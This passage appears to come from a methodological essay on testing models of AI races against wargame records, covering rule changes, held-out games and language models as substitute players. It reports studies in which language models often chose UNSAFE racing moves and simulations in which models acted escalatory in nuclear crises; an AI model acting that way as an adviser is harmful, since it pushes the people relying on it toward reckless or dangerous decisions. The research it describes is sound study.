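A modeller can test for artefacts by changing one rule and seeing whether a move persists. The defection question is an easy place to start because it was optional in *Intelligence Rising*. A researcher could randomly assign groups to play with or without it. Other groups could play without extra checks on American takeovers, with a hidden last turn, or with facilitators who did not help design the game.

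Small changes to the rules can have large effects, at least on language models. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which four small models played four repeated two-player games with two choices each. In some versions, the models could exchange one sentence before play. Allowing this reduced how often they switched choices between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, on average across 96 comparisons. A researcher who recorded only one version could easily mistake the effect of the communication rule for a stable habit.

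It would be difficult to run enough games to test whether the question affects defection. If defection occurred in 70% of games with the question and 40% of games without it, a researcher would need about 42 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 84 games, almost twice the published record of *Intelligence Rising*, and each would have to include an agreement that a player could break.

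Old games offer a partial substitute. In 2023, the designers of *Intelligence Rising* added a "policy tree" that set out policies for governing advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with this feature out of their study. Comparing games with and without the policy tree could show whether governments remain slow and reactive when they have a menu of policies. But later players also knew more about AI risk, so the policy tree might not explain the whole difference.

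Replaying a single turn would take less time. A researcher could give many teams the same written position, ask half of them the defection question, and record only each team's next move. One group could work through several positions in an evening. This would show whether the question causes betrayal, but not how a betrayal affects the rest of the game.

### Setting half the games aside

A modeller who has read every game can always build a model that fits them, so it is fairer to test the model on games that were not used to build it. The modeller can build it from half the games, fix its players, actions and rules, and then count how many moves in the other half it can express.

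Suppose a researcher extends the original race model using 21 of 43 games, then codes 400 moves from the remaining 22. The original model can represent 120 of these moves (30%), and the extended model can represent 320 (80%). The additions therefore capture patterns that recur in other games. If coverage had risen only to 35%, the additions would mostly have captured moves peculiar to the first 21 games.

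The researcher needs a strict definition of "express", because otherwise an action called "do something else" would cover every move without explaining any. The model should specify who can make the move, how it changes the payoffs or the players' knowledge, and how others can respond. The researcher should also report the moves the model leaves out by kind, since missing 80 minor trade deals may matter less than missing one nuclear attack.

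If the researcher divides the games so that the same facilitator ran some in each half, the model might succeed by reproducing that person's rulings. It would be a harder test to build the model from one facilitator's games and try it on another's.

The same counts can give a rough estimate of the chance that the next move will be of a kind not yet recorded. In a method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, this chance is roughly the number of kinds of move seen exactly once divided by the total number of moves. If 16 kinds occur only once among the 400 moves, about 4% of moves in similar games should be of a new kind. The method does not identify those moves, and the estimate applies only to similar players and rules. A low figure for games among AI researchers would not show how often a group of generals might make new kinds of move.

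This test needs a reasonably complete record of every game, but facilitators filled in forms for only 17 of the 43. Coverage also tends to rise when modellers add moves, so they cannot use it to decide when to stop.

### Removing each addition

To decide when to stop adding to the model, the modeller can remove one addition at a time and check whether the recommended policy changes. The insider example, in which B can race only after learning A's method, illustrates this test.

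A government can afford only one of two policies. Protecting whistleblowers would raise the probability that an insider exposes A's racing from 10% to 20%. Funding safety research would leave that probability at 10% but cut every risk of disaster by a quarter. After an exposure, B catches up and attacks A in the full model, but only catches up in the reduced model. The better policy is the one that leaves the lower risk of disaster, and which one does so depends on how large a penalty A faces when exposed.

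| A's penalty when exposed | Better policy without the attack | Better policy with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Below 53 | Safety research | Safety research |
| 53 to 68 | Safety research | Protecting whistleblowers |
| Above 68 | Protecting whistleblowers | Protecting whistleblowers |

With a penalty of 60, for example, A races in the reduced model even if the government protects whistleblowers. The risk of disaster is then 24%, compared with 16.5% under safety research. In the full model, fear of an attack makes A hold back, so protecting whistleblowers reduces the risk to zero, while safety research leaves it at almost 19%.

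If the penalty could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80, the attack changes the recommendation in three-eighths of that range and belongs in the model. If the penalty is certainly above 70, the modeller can leave the attack out without changing the advice, but only when the question is which of these two policies to choose. The attack also matters for estimating how dangerous the race is, because with a penalty of 45 and whistleblower protection in place, it raises the risk of disaster from 24% to 30%.

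A real model would have more uncertain numbers, so the modeller would have to draw many combinations from their plausible ranges and count how often the ranking changes. Removing moves one at a time can also miss interactions, like the one between nationalization and secrecy, so the modeller would have to remove them in pairs too. Seven additions make 21 pairs, which a computer can test quickly if the model is small.

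### Can language models supply the missing games?

Few research groups could organize 84 games with people, but language models could play them quickly. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simulation of HAIWIRE, an exercise in which players respond to an incident involving AI. A small group of people may need 20 minutes or more, while one model standing in for the whole group took less than a minute on a consumer graphics processor.

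For AI races, *Humans Are More Diverse* provides the most direct evidence on whether the records would resemble those of human games. Its two-company race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader wins 100 but may lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often it chose UNSAFE. The researchers compared 420 records of play by seven models with 340 from people in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han.

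Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time, while the language models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%, but it responded much less to its opponent. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, accounting for 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Despite the similar averages, a modeller who used GPT-5.4-nano's games to estimate how people respond to a betrayal would get a badly wrong answer.

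People also played in more varied ways. Their games included all eleven of the common patterns the researchers found, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. A thousand more games with the same model might therefore add very little.

Giving the models different personalities does not solve this. When the researchers changed a model's description from the most cautious to the most daring, UNSAFE choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitudes to risk measured before the game were almost unrelated to how often they chose UNSAFE. The models responded to the description as an instruction, so the researcher who wrote it largely determined the result.

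The study also included races with three, four and five companies, though only language models played them. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as companies were added. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, so we can't tell from these results whether a race model needs more than two players.

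Researchers should also check that a model can follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the position and 17% about expected payoffs. Today's strongest models are far more capable, so these error rates are weak evidence of how they would perform. The check is still worth repeating for any model that supplies data, because a single mistake about the position can affect every later round.

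A modeller cannot discover a new move from a race with only two choices. Ricci's game was richer, with messages, ceasefires and ultimatums, but the program silently discarded illegal actions, among which a modeller might have found something unexpected. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* defends structured games by comparing them to chess, which allows deep creativity within strict rules. The comparison holds for new plans but not for new moves, since a chess player cannot invent a piece.

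Open-ended games between models avoid this restriction. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified them partly by how much creativity they allowed players and adjudicators. Creativity matters in both roles here, because a player's new idea can't affect the game if the adjudicator can't decide what it does. Matlin and colleagues argue that language models are rapidly approaching human experts in strategic planning and will eventually surpass them. If so, models could become a very good source of moves that people have missed, even if they remain a poor guide to how often people would make them.

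Language models could also play alongside people. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, have tried this with a system called Snow Globe (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025, *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*). People joined or opposed characters played by language models in open-ended games. A researcher could use such a system to run a game with one human team instead of four, which would make it easier to recruit people from outside the usual AI policy circles. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that wider access to these tools will produce more diverse ideas.

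For now, models are most useful for suggesting moves and for rehearsing experiments before people play them. If changing the defection question doesn't change how several quite different models respond, a researcher with a limited budget might test another rule first. But the final estimate of how people respond should come from experiments with people.

The one exception is that a modeller might need to include a government's AI adviser as well as the government itself, particularly if both sides in a race consult the same model. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe the alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that followed recent simulations of nuclear crises. Those simulations are weak evidence of what a president would do alone, but they become more relevant if the president relies on a language model for advice. Matlin and colleagues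 report that military organizations have begun using such models to explore the consequences of real decisions.
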